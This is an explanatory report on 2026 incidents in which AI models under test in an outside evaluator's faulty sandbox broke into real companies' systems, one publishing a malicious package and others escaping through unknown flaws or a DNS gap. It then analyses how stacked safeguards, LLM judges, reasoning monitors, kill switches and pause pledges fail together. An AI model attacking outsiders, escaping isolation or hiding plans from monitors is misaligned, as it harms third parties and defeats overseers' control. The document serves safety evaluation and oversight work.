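To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six runs, a reviewer would have to read about 55,000 transcripts. At ten minutes each, that would take more than 9,000 hours, or about five years' work for one person. A 1% sample would find one of the six only about 6% of the time. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every break-in. If the reviewer recognises only four in five, the number of transcripts needed for a 95% chance rises to about 69,000.

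A reviewer looking for any contact with the internet might have needed to read far fewer transcripts, since models may have gone online in many runs without attacking anyone. Automated monitoring is faster than human reading, but Irregular points out that transcripts of hacking tests are full of suspicious activity that is part of the exercise. Among 141,006 runs, a monitor that caught every break-in but also flagged 5% of ordinary runs would raise about 7,050 false alarms and six real ones.

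Trying to connect to the internet before the test is much easier. A tester tries to reach an outside address from a machine that the model will use. One successful attempt shows that the path is open, whether or not the model later uses it. A failed attempt shows only that one route from one machine is closed, so the tester has to try the other routes and machines, and repeat the check when the configuration changes. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation.

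OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI (2026), the test environment gave the models no direct internet access, and they got out through a previously unknown flaw. A simple connection test would have passed, so it would not have prevented the break-in.

### What the first review got wrong

In its July review, Anthropic used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found these tests in August while assembling transcripts for an outside review. The tests included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. This brought the total to seven runs.

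Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This result is more reassuring than the first review, but it still depends on the scan recognising signs of internet access and Claude judging the flagged transcripts correctly.

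A record of each run's network settings would have made the first search simpler. In an SC Media commentary, a security specialist recommends that testers keep such records so that a customer can check whether its own runs used a faulty configuration. The specialist adds that a contract promising isolation is no substitute for these records.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training, because the models appeared to believe that the real systems were part of the simulation. In September Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had written.

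Its researchers restarted the models from points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

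The false statement in the prompt therefore can't fully explain what the models did. Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that they acted recklessly. It also said that the incidents would not have occurred if the machines had been offline as intended. Both findings can be true, because an offline machine protects outsiders even from a reckless model. The models' recklessness also doesn't weaken the evidence that staff were falsely assured, since that evidence comes from what the staff believed and did.

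### One evaluator, four developers

Other developers had used Irregular too. Its tests led to disclosures by four companies:

| Developer | When the incidents became public | What the models entered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July; a fourth incident in September | Three organisations in the first three incidents, and other outside systems in the fourth |
| OpenAI | 4 August | A real website with the same name as the fictional target |
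| Meta | Early August | An outside company's systems |
| Google | 18 September | Three companies' systems |

The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular told Reuters Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's. After Google's confirmation, Irregular said the same of all four companies' cases and that it had informed the developers in late July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that a single faulty test environment is a supplier-management problem, whereas four developers separately losing control of their models would mainly have been about what the models can do.

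The shared evaluator was a common cause, and a simple calculation shows how it changes the risk. Suppose any evaluator has a 5% chance of leaving a connection open in a given year. If four developers use four evaluators that fail independently, the chance that all four developers are affected is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = about 1 in 160,000.

If they share one evaluator, the chance is 1 in 20. Sharing also lowers the chance that at least one developer is affected, from about 19% to 5%, while the average number affected each year stays at 0.2. But when a failure happens, it affects every developer. A developer also can't be reassured when its competitors find no problem, because they all rely on the same set-up.

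These tests can also harm the same outsider repeatedly. Irregular said that models from several customers had targeted the real domain that shared a name with the fictional company in its test. It had checked the name when it designed the test but missed the match because the domain was not widely known.

But a shared evaluator can spread a warning quickly. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. One repair could then protect every customer. The public learned more slowly. Google confirmed its incidents only after a newspaper report, about seven weeks after Anthropic's disclosure.

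Google told journalists that it had not needed to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Its Gemini model had entered the three companies' systems but stopped by itself each time. This is some evidence that the model's own restraint can act as a second safety layer, but three cases are too few to show that it is reliable. A model that stopped only 37% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of stopping in all three.

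Anthropic's research model also stopped by itself, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it continued the attack in most of the new runs. Anthropic concluded that the original stop might have been luck. Even if a model always stops after breaking in, the break-in has already done some harm.

### Disagreements over Irregular's account

Irregular said in its own account, published in August, that the disclosures did not describe materially separate incidents and that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's database.

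This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that its first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario. The matching company name explains why models attacked that company, but not how a malicious package reached a public library. An open connection shared by several scenarios would explain both.

The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objected that a shared root cause does not make several break-ins one incident. He also criticised the lack of dates and the absence of any way for outsiders to verify the improvements. Irregular gave no total for the incidents, and a week earlier it had declined to say whether other customers were affected, according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

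Woodward's distinction between root causes and break-ins matters because a count of root causes (there may have been only one) helps repair the test environment, while a count of break-ins shows how many outsiders need to know that a model was in their systems. Irregular said it had ensured the affected parties were notified, but without a total, nobody outside the companies can check whether all of them were.

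It is also unclear how the connection came to be open. A "misunderstanding" suggests that the two companies had different ideas of what the test required, and Irregular does use internet access in some tests to make them realistic. If it was a "misconfiguration", that suggests they agreed and someone made a mistake. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave the second explanation on 3 November, saying that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular had corrected the problem the same day (EconoTimes, *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, 2026). If so, those tests were never isolated, and the first attempt to connect would have revealed this.

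METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, may be able to settle some of these questions. Anthropic announced in September that METR would investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks. It said METR would have access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees, who could share confidential information. By 5 November METR had published reviews of other Anthropic safety work but no report on the break-ins.

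## Whether stacked AI safeguards fail independently

In the hacking tests of 2026, one faulty test environment affected four AI developers at once. A single cause can also defeat several safeguards within one company. Developers increasingly stack safeguards because none is reliable enough alone, so the protection depends on how often the layers miss the same dangers.

### The case for many layers

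*Putting up Bumpers* (2025), an essay on Anthropic's alignment blog, calls for "many largely-independent lines of defense" against models that don't act as their developers intend. It covers early systems that match human experts in at least some important fields. The developer would examine such a model after training with several methods, such as inspecting its internal activity, trying to provoke bad behaviour and monitoring it after release. If any method gave a clear warning, the developer would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again.

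Anthropic accepts that no single method is robust enough to rely on, but expects about six good ones together to detect any potentially catastrophic misalignment in such a system. To get past them all, a model would have to keep its intentions out of both its internal activity and its written reasoning, and tell real opportunities from tests. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI also favour defence in depth.

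Anthropic warns that if developers keep retraining after many models fail the checks, the one that finally passes may have been selected for evading them. Suppose nine in ten attempts produce a misaligned model, the checks together miss 1% of these, and every well-aligned model passes. Out of 1,000 attempts, 9 misaligned models and 100 aligned ones would pass, so about one in 12 of the models that passed would be misaligned. If the checks tended to miss the same models, and so together missed 5%, 45 misaligned models would pass, making up almost one in three.

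### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose three filters screen requests to an AI system, and each misses 10% of the dangerous ones. If they fail independently, the product rule gives a joint miss rate of 0.1%. Now suppose that a tenth of each filter's misses come from a cause that defeats all three. For example, none of them may be able to read Telugu, an Indian language, when a user types it in Latin letters. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe this problem for filters on a model's input and output. The shared cause alone lets through 1% of dangerous requests, and each filter misses another 9% independently. The joint miss rate is then

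0.01 + 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09 = about 0.011, or 1.1%,

which is more than ten times the rate for independent filters.

Almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so adding more filters with the same weakness would barely help. A fourth filter would lower the joint failure rate only from 1.07% to 1.01%, while halving how often the shared cause occurs would lower it to about 0.6%.

A filter on the user's prompt does not protect against instructions hidden in a document that the model retrieves later, because the filter does not check that document.

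Layers can fail together even without a shared part, because some cases are hard for all of them. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the mathematics for a model that writes code and another that checks it, following work by Eckhardt and Lee from 1985. The same formula works for two filters:

chance that both miss = (average miss rate of the first × average miss rate of the second) + covariance.

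The covariance is positive when the cases that one filter tends to miss are also the ones the other tends to miss. Suppose one dangerous request in ten is hard, and each filter misses 55% of the hard requests and 5% of the easy ones. Each then misses 10% overall. Even if the two filters fail independently on any particular request, together they miss

0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55 = 3.25%,

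instead of 1%. But if the second filter found a different tenth of the requests hard, the pair would miss only 0.75%. Layers that differ in the right way can therefore do better than independent ones.

### Programs that made the same mistakes

Software engineers once hoped to get very reliable programs by having several people write the same program separately, running all the versions and accepting the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

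Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

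Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on some inputs eight versions failed at once. If the versions had failed independently, the chance of that happening at least once in a million tests would have been less than one in a billion, even at the highest failure rates those figures allow. Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded software, quotes Knight and Leveson's conclusion rejecting independence at the 99% confidence level. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

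In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They made 69 attempts, using combinations of five coding tools, 23 models from several makers and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the entry test. Over a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

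Many of the programs contained the same geometrical error. They had to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Changing the tool or the language often made no difference. Of the 158 pairs in which the programs came from different tools and both had some failures, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

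Majority voting still cut the average number of failed inputs from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and without it single programs would have averaged about 173. Much of the gain therefore came from outvoting that program. Voting couldn't remove the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

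Three stacked filters fail only when all three miss the danger, while three versions that vote fail when any two are wrong in the same way. The experiments are evidence that separate development does not ensure independence, but their failure rates don't carry over to AI filters.

### Seven techniques and seven weaknesses

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in techniques for making AI systems behave as intended. They chose seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

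- **Cost:** developers won't accept the expense or the loss of performance.
- **Capability:** AI systems become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Early deception:** models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' aims.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to defeat the checks on them.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely.
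- **Hard evaluation:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Bad generalisation:** good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

For each technique, they judged from the published literature whether each condition was a weakness, was not one, or was unclear. Their table of results comes to this:

| Technique | How it works | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers, and training favours the better ones | Capability, early deception, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, bad generalisation |
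| AI feedback | Another AI system rates the answers against written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | The same six as AI feedback |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, bad generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal activity linked to ideas such as honesty | Early deception, bad generalisation |
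| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and a stronger one learns from the results | Cost, bad generalisation |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, the three cheapest techniques to add to current models, share five weaknesses. Using all three may therefore give much less protection than three independent safeguards would. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, bad generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them.

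The scores are judgements rather than measurements, and some are debatable. For example, Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table lists it as susceptible to neither. The method also gives no probabilities. Two techniques could share five weaknesses that never matter in practice, while another two share one that defeats both every time. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and it is more useful for choosing which combinations to test than for estimating how often they fail.

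### Rules and judges for AI agents

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint failures directly. An AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks, can delete a database with a single command. Developers therefore have each action checked before it runs. Some checks are fixed rules that match patterns in the command's text. Others are "judges", language models that allow or block each proposed action.

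Yang ran one set of 174 rules and four judges on 1,119 example actions, of which 560 deserved blocking. Three of the judges were Anthropic models and the fourth was from OpenAI. Two of the pairs illustrate the main result:

| Pair | Misses alone | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

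The rules and the judge missed about as many actions together as independent layers would. The two judges missed almost five times as many.

To compare different stacks, Yang calculated how many independent layers would have the same joint miss rate:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(typical miss rate of one layer).

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the typical rate is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates (for two layers, the square root of their product). For the two judges, ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so the second judge adds about a third of a layer. Two independent layers would score 2. If one layer missed everything the other missed, the score would be 1 if their miss rates were equal and somewhat higher if they differed.

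These figures count a request for human review as a catch, which is reasonable only if someone is there to do the review. When Yang counted such requests as misses, one judge's miss rate rose from 1.4% to 9.8%, and five of the study's conclusions changed. Under this count, pairs of judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules with a judge 1.9 to 2.1.

A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to what it added. Extra rules for cloud computing reduced the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. Yang also compared adding the rules to three judges with adding a fourth judge. Across the four possible groups of three, and on the stricter count, the rules caught 86 actions the judges had missed, and the fourth judge caught 22.

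The good result for rules has several limits:

- **Coverage.** The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set about areas such as cloud computing and databases, compared with about 6% in the other two sets. Yang had developed the rules and had used one of those sets to tune them and the other to fill gaps.
- **Another team's examples.** On 558 risky commands that other researchers had collected, every layer missed most cases. The rules and a judge were then only about midway between complete overlap and independence.
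- **Sample size.** Seven joint misses in 560 cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang found no correlation between the rules and the judges but could not establish that they were independent.
- **Attackers.** Nobody adapted the actions to get past both layers, so the miss rates apply to ordinary test cases.

A problem with one judge shows how a developer could test one safeguard and run another. In 50 of 112 batches, the service answered with a different model version from the one Yang requested. In 36 of those batches, only a log entry showed this. The pattern of joint failures remained when Yang repeated the tests with fixed model versions, but the miss rates of individual judges changed considerably.

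### Judges from different makers

Yang found that using judges from different companies did little to make them independent. Yang paired a judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with each of the other four judges. The pairs were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers on the stricter count, about the same as two judges from one company. Yang also cites Kim and colleagues, who found in 2025 that when models from different makers both got a question wrong, they agreed in a majority of cases.

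*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar lack of independence among AI models that grade other AI systems' answers. Nine such judges from seven model families decided what follows from short texts, and the researchers compared their decisions with 100 human ratings of each item. The panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges and was not meaningfully better than its best member.

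*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that ten judges were worth 3.51. A standard formula explains how a modest correlation can cost so many votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With ten judges and r = 0.2, the result is about 3.6. With the same r, even a thousand judges would be worth no more than five. Unanimous agreement among ten judges is thus much weaker evidence than it looks.

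Differences between models reduced the overlap in errors somewhat. Two judges that differed only in the random numbers used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and decision models, another kind of automated judge, score work against a set of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. The cause could be shared training, the same literal reading of the criteria, or disagreement among the human raters, but the data could not distinguish between these explanations. A new type of judge is therefore not necessarily independent of the old one. None of these three studies tested a safeguard against dangerous actions, but together with Yang's results they suggest that changing suppliers is a weak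 remedy.

### What an overlapping layer is worth

Overlapping layers can still prevent harm. In Yang's example, adding a second judge cut the misses from 10.5% to 5.2%, which may well justify its cost. The danger comes from treating the pair as though it missed only 1.1%. A developer who believed that figure might let the agent attempt nine times as many dangerous actions and expect no more harm than with one judge. It would actually get about four and a half times as much:

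9 × 0.052 / 0.105 = about 4.5.

If the number of dangerous actions only doubled, the second judge's benefit would almost disappear. None of these studies records a developer making such a decision, so they show how large the error could be but not whether anyone has acted on it.

Some of the correlation may come from hard cases. Yang estimated how difficult each action was from the mistakes of the layers outside the pair, and found that difficulty could explain 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint failures, depending on the method. The measure of difficulty was imperfect, so the rest does not necessarily come from a shared flaw in the models.

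The explanation affects the choice of remedy, but not the number of dangerous actions that get through. If both judges tend to make errors on the same cases, a third probably will too. It may be better to train one judge on those cases or add a check that works differently. Ghanem argues that fixed code analysers and mathematical proofs can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover. But every check may still miss a fault in the specification, because they all compare the program against it.

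Developers can test how much their layers overlap by running every layer on the same dangerous cases and recording which ones each misses. They need each layer's results as well as the joint miss rate, because a working layer can hide another's failure, as one control pod did on the Deepwater Horizon. To support a joint miss rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, they would need about 3,000 dangerous test cases without a joint miss, and for a rate below one in a million, about three million. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software requires.

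## How to tell a checkable AI safeguard from an apparent one

A developer can run all its safeguards on the same dangerous cases and count what gets through. Customers, regulators and journalists usually have only the developer's description, and a useless safeguard can have the same description as a working one. Six questions, each drawn from an earlier failure, help an outsider tell them apart:

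1. **What exactly does it prevent?** The last-resort ram on the Deepwater Horizon could cut pipe in the centre of the well, but not pipe against the side.
2. **What happens when it trips, and who or what acts?** No weapon covered the mines at Kasserine.
3. **When did someone last test it end to end, in the configuration now in use?** The Deepwater Horizon's crew closed the ram every week, but through a different circuit from the one the emergency system used.
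4. **Would the test have failed if the safeguard were absent?** At Buncefield the test began by raising the lever, so a disabled switch could pass.
5. **What does it share with the other layers?** In 2026 four AI developers relied on the same outside evaluator, whose faulty set-up affected them all.
6. **Who outside the developer can see the evidence?** The Therac-25's manufacturer refused to release its source code.

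A developer that replies "we use several layers of protection" has not answered any of these questions. OpenAI has disclosed enough about its monitoring for an outsider to work through at least the second one.

### From the alarm to the stop

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was using classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) it produces. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming up. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

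According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI in November described a "Control Room" that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. The control is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each research team building its own off switch.

The 35 seconds cover only the last step, after someone gives the command to stop. If the alert and the staff response each take the full half-hour, the model keeps working for an hour before that command. An hour was long enough for real systems to run the malicious package that Mythos 5 published. OpenAI now stops a training job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

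An end-to-end test would time the whole chain by connecting from the model's machine to a harmless outside address and measuring how long the model kept producing output. Testing only the stop command would leave the monitoring and the alert unchecked. Stop commands can fail too. *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* (Tom's Hardware) reports that David Robinson, who had worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, cited a recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent.

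### Tests that a missing safeguard would fail

The most direct test of a safeguard is to attempt the forbidden action in a harmless form. The tester also has to try it with the safeguard off, to see how much the safeguard itself prevents. Suppose a tester sends an AI product 100 forbidden requests, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous material, and 98 produce no forbidden answer. The developer credits the product's output filter. With the filter off, the model itself refuses 95 of the same requests. The filter therefore stopped only three of the five forbidden answers the model gave, so its failure rate is 40% rather than the 2% implied by the first test alone.

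When a network block appears to stop a connection, the tester should check that the same connection succeeds from a machine without the block. Otherwise, the connection may have failed because the outside address was down.

People may not think of every route out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models continuously trying to reach the internet, escape security boundaries and contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. A model in training had found such a route on 20 September, through a gap in the settings for DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. A tester who only tried to load a web page could have missed it. But a failed attack by a model is weaker evidence than a failed scripted connection, because the model may not have tried its hardest.

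Monitoring needs a different test, in which the tester plants known examples of misbehaviour among ordinary records. If the monitor flags 45 of 50 planted examples, its detection rate is probably between 78% and 97%. If it also flags nine real cases, the best estimate is that there were ten and it missed one. This assumes that real misbehaviour is as easy to spot as the planted kind, which is doubtful because testers can plant only what they have thought of.

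Attacks by outside testers can show that a monitor is beatable, but they don't measure how often it fails in ordinary use. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had discovered several new vulnerabilities.

Testers also need to check their own equipment before each run. Inspect Cyber's *Configuration Validation*, a guide to a British government tool for hacking tests, recommends running a known solution to every challenge before giving the challenge to a model. Any score below perfect suggests a misconfiguration. A change in Kali Linux, an operating system for security work, once made many such challenges impossible to solve, and developers could have wrongly concluded that the model wasn't capable enough. Developers who automatically reran the known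 solutions after each software change would have noticed the problem sooner. The same routine could include a test that tries to escape the sandbox and passes only if the escape fails.

Test records matter because some faults come to light months later. The SC Media commentary on the 2026 break-ins recommends that evaluators record details of each run, including the version of the test environment, the network rules in force, the permitted targets, and the settings of the model and its safeguards. It also calls for contracts that require evaluators to warn a customer when they find a relevant fault during another customer's test.

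### What a proof covers

A test samples some cases, whereas a formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets a precise specification in every case. Suppose a gateway should forward messages only to addresses on an approved list. A proof could establish that no message, however strange, makes it do anything else. But the proof would assume that:

- all traffic passes through the gateway;
- the hardware and the software beneath the gateway work as described;
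- the services on the approved list can't themselves pass messages on.

The escape that ended at Hugging Face shows how such an assumption can fail. OpenAI's models got out through an unknown flaw in a service that fetched software packages for them. Even a correct proof about a gateway that permitted this service would not have kept the models off the internet.

Proof is much harder to apply to the model itself, because nobody has an exact specification for "never helps a criminal" like the one an engineer can write for "sends nothing to an unlisted address". For now, proofs are best suited to small programs around a model, such as the gateway, the stop command or the storage for its records.

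### Five protections compared

The six questions give very different answers for five common protections.

| Question | Prompt saying there is no internet access | Network block | Output filter | Monitoring of written reasoning | Company's promise to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it prevent? | Nothing directly; the model may not look for a connection | Connections by the routes it covers | Harmful answers it can recognise | Nothing alone; it detects plans the model writes down | Further development without adequate safeguards |
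| What acts when it trips? | Nothing | The network refuses the connection | The software withholds the answer | Staff or an automatic stop, if someone has linked one | The company's leaders, if they agree that the condition applies |
| How can someone test it end to end? | Check whether the statement is true | Try every route from the machine in use | Send harmless stand-ins for forbidden requests | Plant a plan in the reasoning and time the stop | Hold a drill with an invented test result |
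| Would the test fail without it? | No; the model might stay offline anyway | Yes, if the address is reachable from elsewhere | Only if the model would otherwise answer | Only if no other monitor would notice | A drill might; a year without a pause shows nothing |
| What does it share with other layers? | It is true only if the network block works | Settings and services common to many machines | Blind spots, such as a language no filter reads | The model that it watches also writes the evidence | Managers and commercial pressures |
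| Who outside can check it? | Anyone with the prompt and the network settings | Evaluators with access to the machines | Any customer can try it; few can switch it off | Evaluators with access to the raw reasoning | Anyone can read the promise, but few can see whether its condition applies |

The prompt is the least like a safeguard. The network block is the easiest to check, because a script can test it without depending on how a model behaves.

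Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only while the model writes down what it intends to do. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to leave out a bad plan instead of abandoning it. OpenAI therefore recommends hiding the reasoning from the automated graders used in training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three*. Before deploying each model, OpenAI also measures how readily monitors can detect unsafe behaviour in it. An outsider could ask for the latest measurement and its date.

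By 2025, promises to pause development had become common in the AI industry. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies' policies set conditions for halting development if their safeguards were insufficient, but also allowed the companies to update the policies. Anthropic had pledged to pause if its safeguards were insufficient, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

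Even while the pledge was in force, the link between condition and action was weak, because Anthropic judged whether its own safeguards were adequate and could rewrite the policy. But the change was public, so anyone relying on the pledge could learn that it was gone. The staff at Buncefield had no such notice when the lever dropped. To show that the pledge had given false assurance, someone would need to find a decision that relied on it, such as a legislator leaving out a mandatory rule.

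Companies also pause without being required to. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the DNS escape. Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training new frontier models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A past pause is some evidence that a company is willing to accept what it loses by pausing, but not that it would do so again when a competitor is ahead.

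### Safety cases before training

Safety cases, the kind of document that failed on the Nimrod, are now being proposed for AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sets out the basic idea that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

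Several of the proposed measures are specific enough to check:

- Developers attack the sandbox with partly trained versions of the model, and attack every service the model can reach during training.
- They keep transcripts in storage that nobody can edit afterwards.
- They track how often models recognise a test, and set levels at which this blocks further progress.
- A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

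IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior leaders would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. Executives responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The veto addresses a central fault of the Nimrod safety case, where open hazards did not stop anyone from signing. But all the reviewers work for the company that wants the model, so the same deadline could influence them all.

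The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. In November OpenAI added a requirement for a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. The public can read these rules but not the completed safety cases. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure the proposals would be enough, but thought they would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully carried them out.

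### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can see some of what the public can't. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material.

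Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's latest risk report, is in that tier.

In November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) set out their tasks and limits:

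| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can withhold some information and chooses which staff the team meets |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, and a narrower task than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
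| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assessment is the closest to an outside test of a safety case. It examines four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. The other claims depend heavily on the last. If monitors notice half of all attempts, ten attempts would all go unnoticed only about once in 1,000 times, but a single attempt would go unnoticed half the time. If a model can hide its reasoning altogether, a clean record is little evidence against one attempt or ten.

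According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Thezvi and three former OpenAI safety researchers regard the November terms as a retreat from that pledge. One useful protection in Apollo's terms is that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions.

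Readers of these reviews still have to trust the reviewer. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR noted that an Anthropic risk report relied substantially on evidence outsiders can't see, such as internal tests and a staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to withhold this evidence, but it tries to mark which conclusions rest on such evidence, so readers can at least identify them.

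### Laws and the White House accord

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presented its four agreements as supporting that commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord is voluntary, and the companies choose their own evaluators. The public can check whether a company has named an evaluator, but learns only what that evaluator is allowed to publish about the safeguards.

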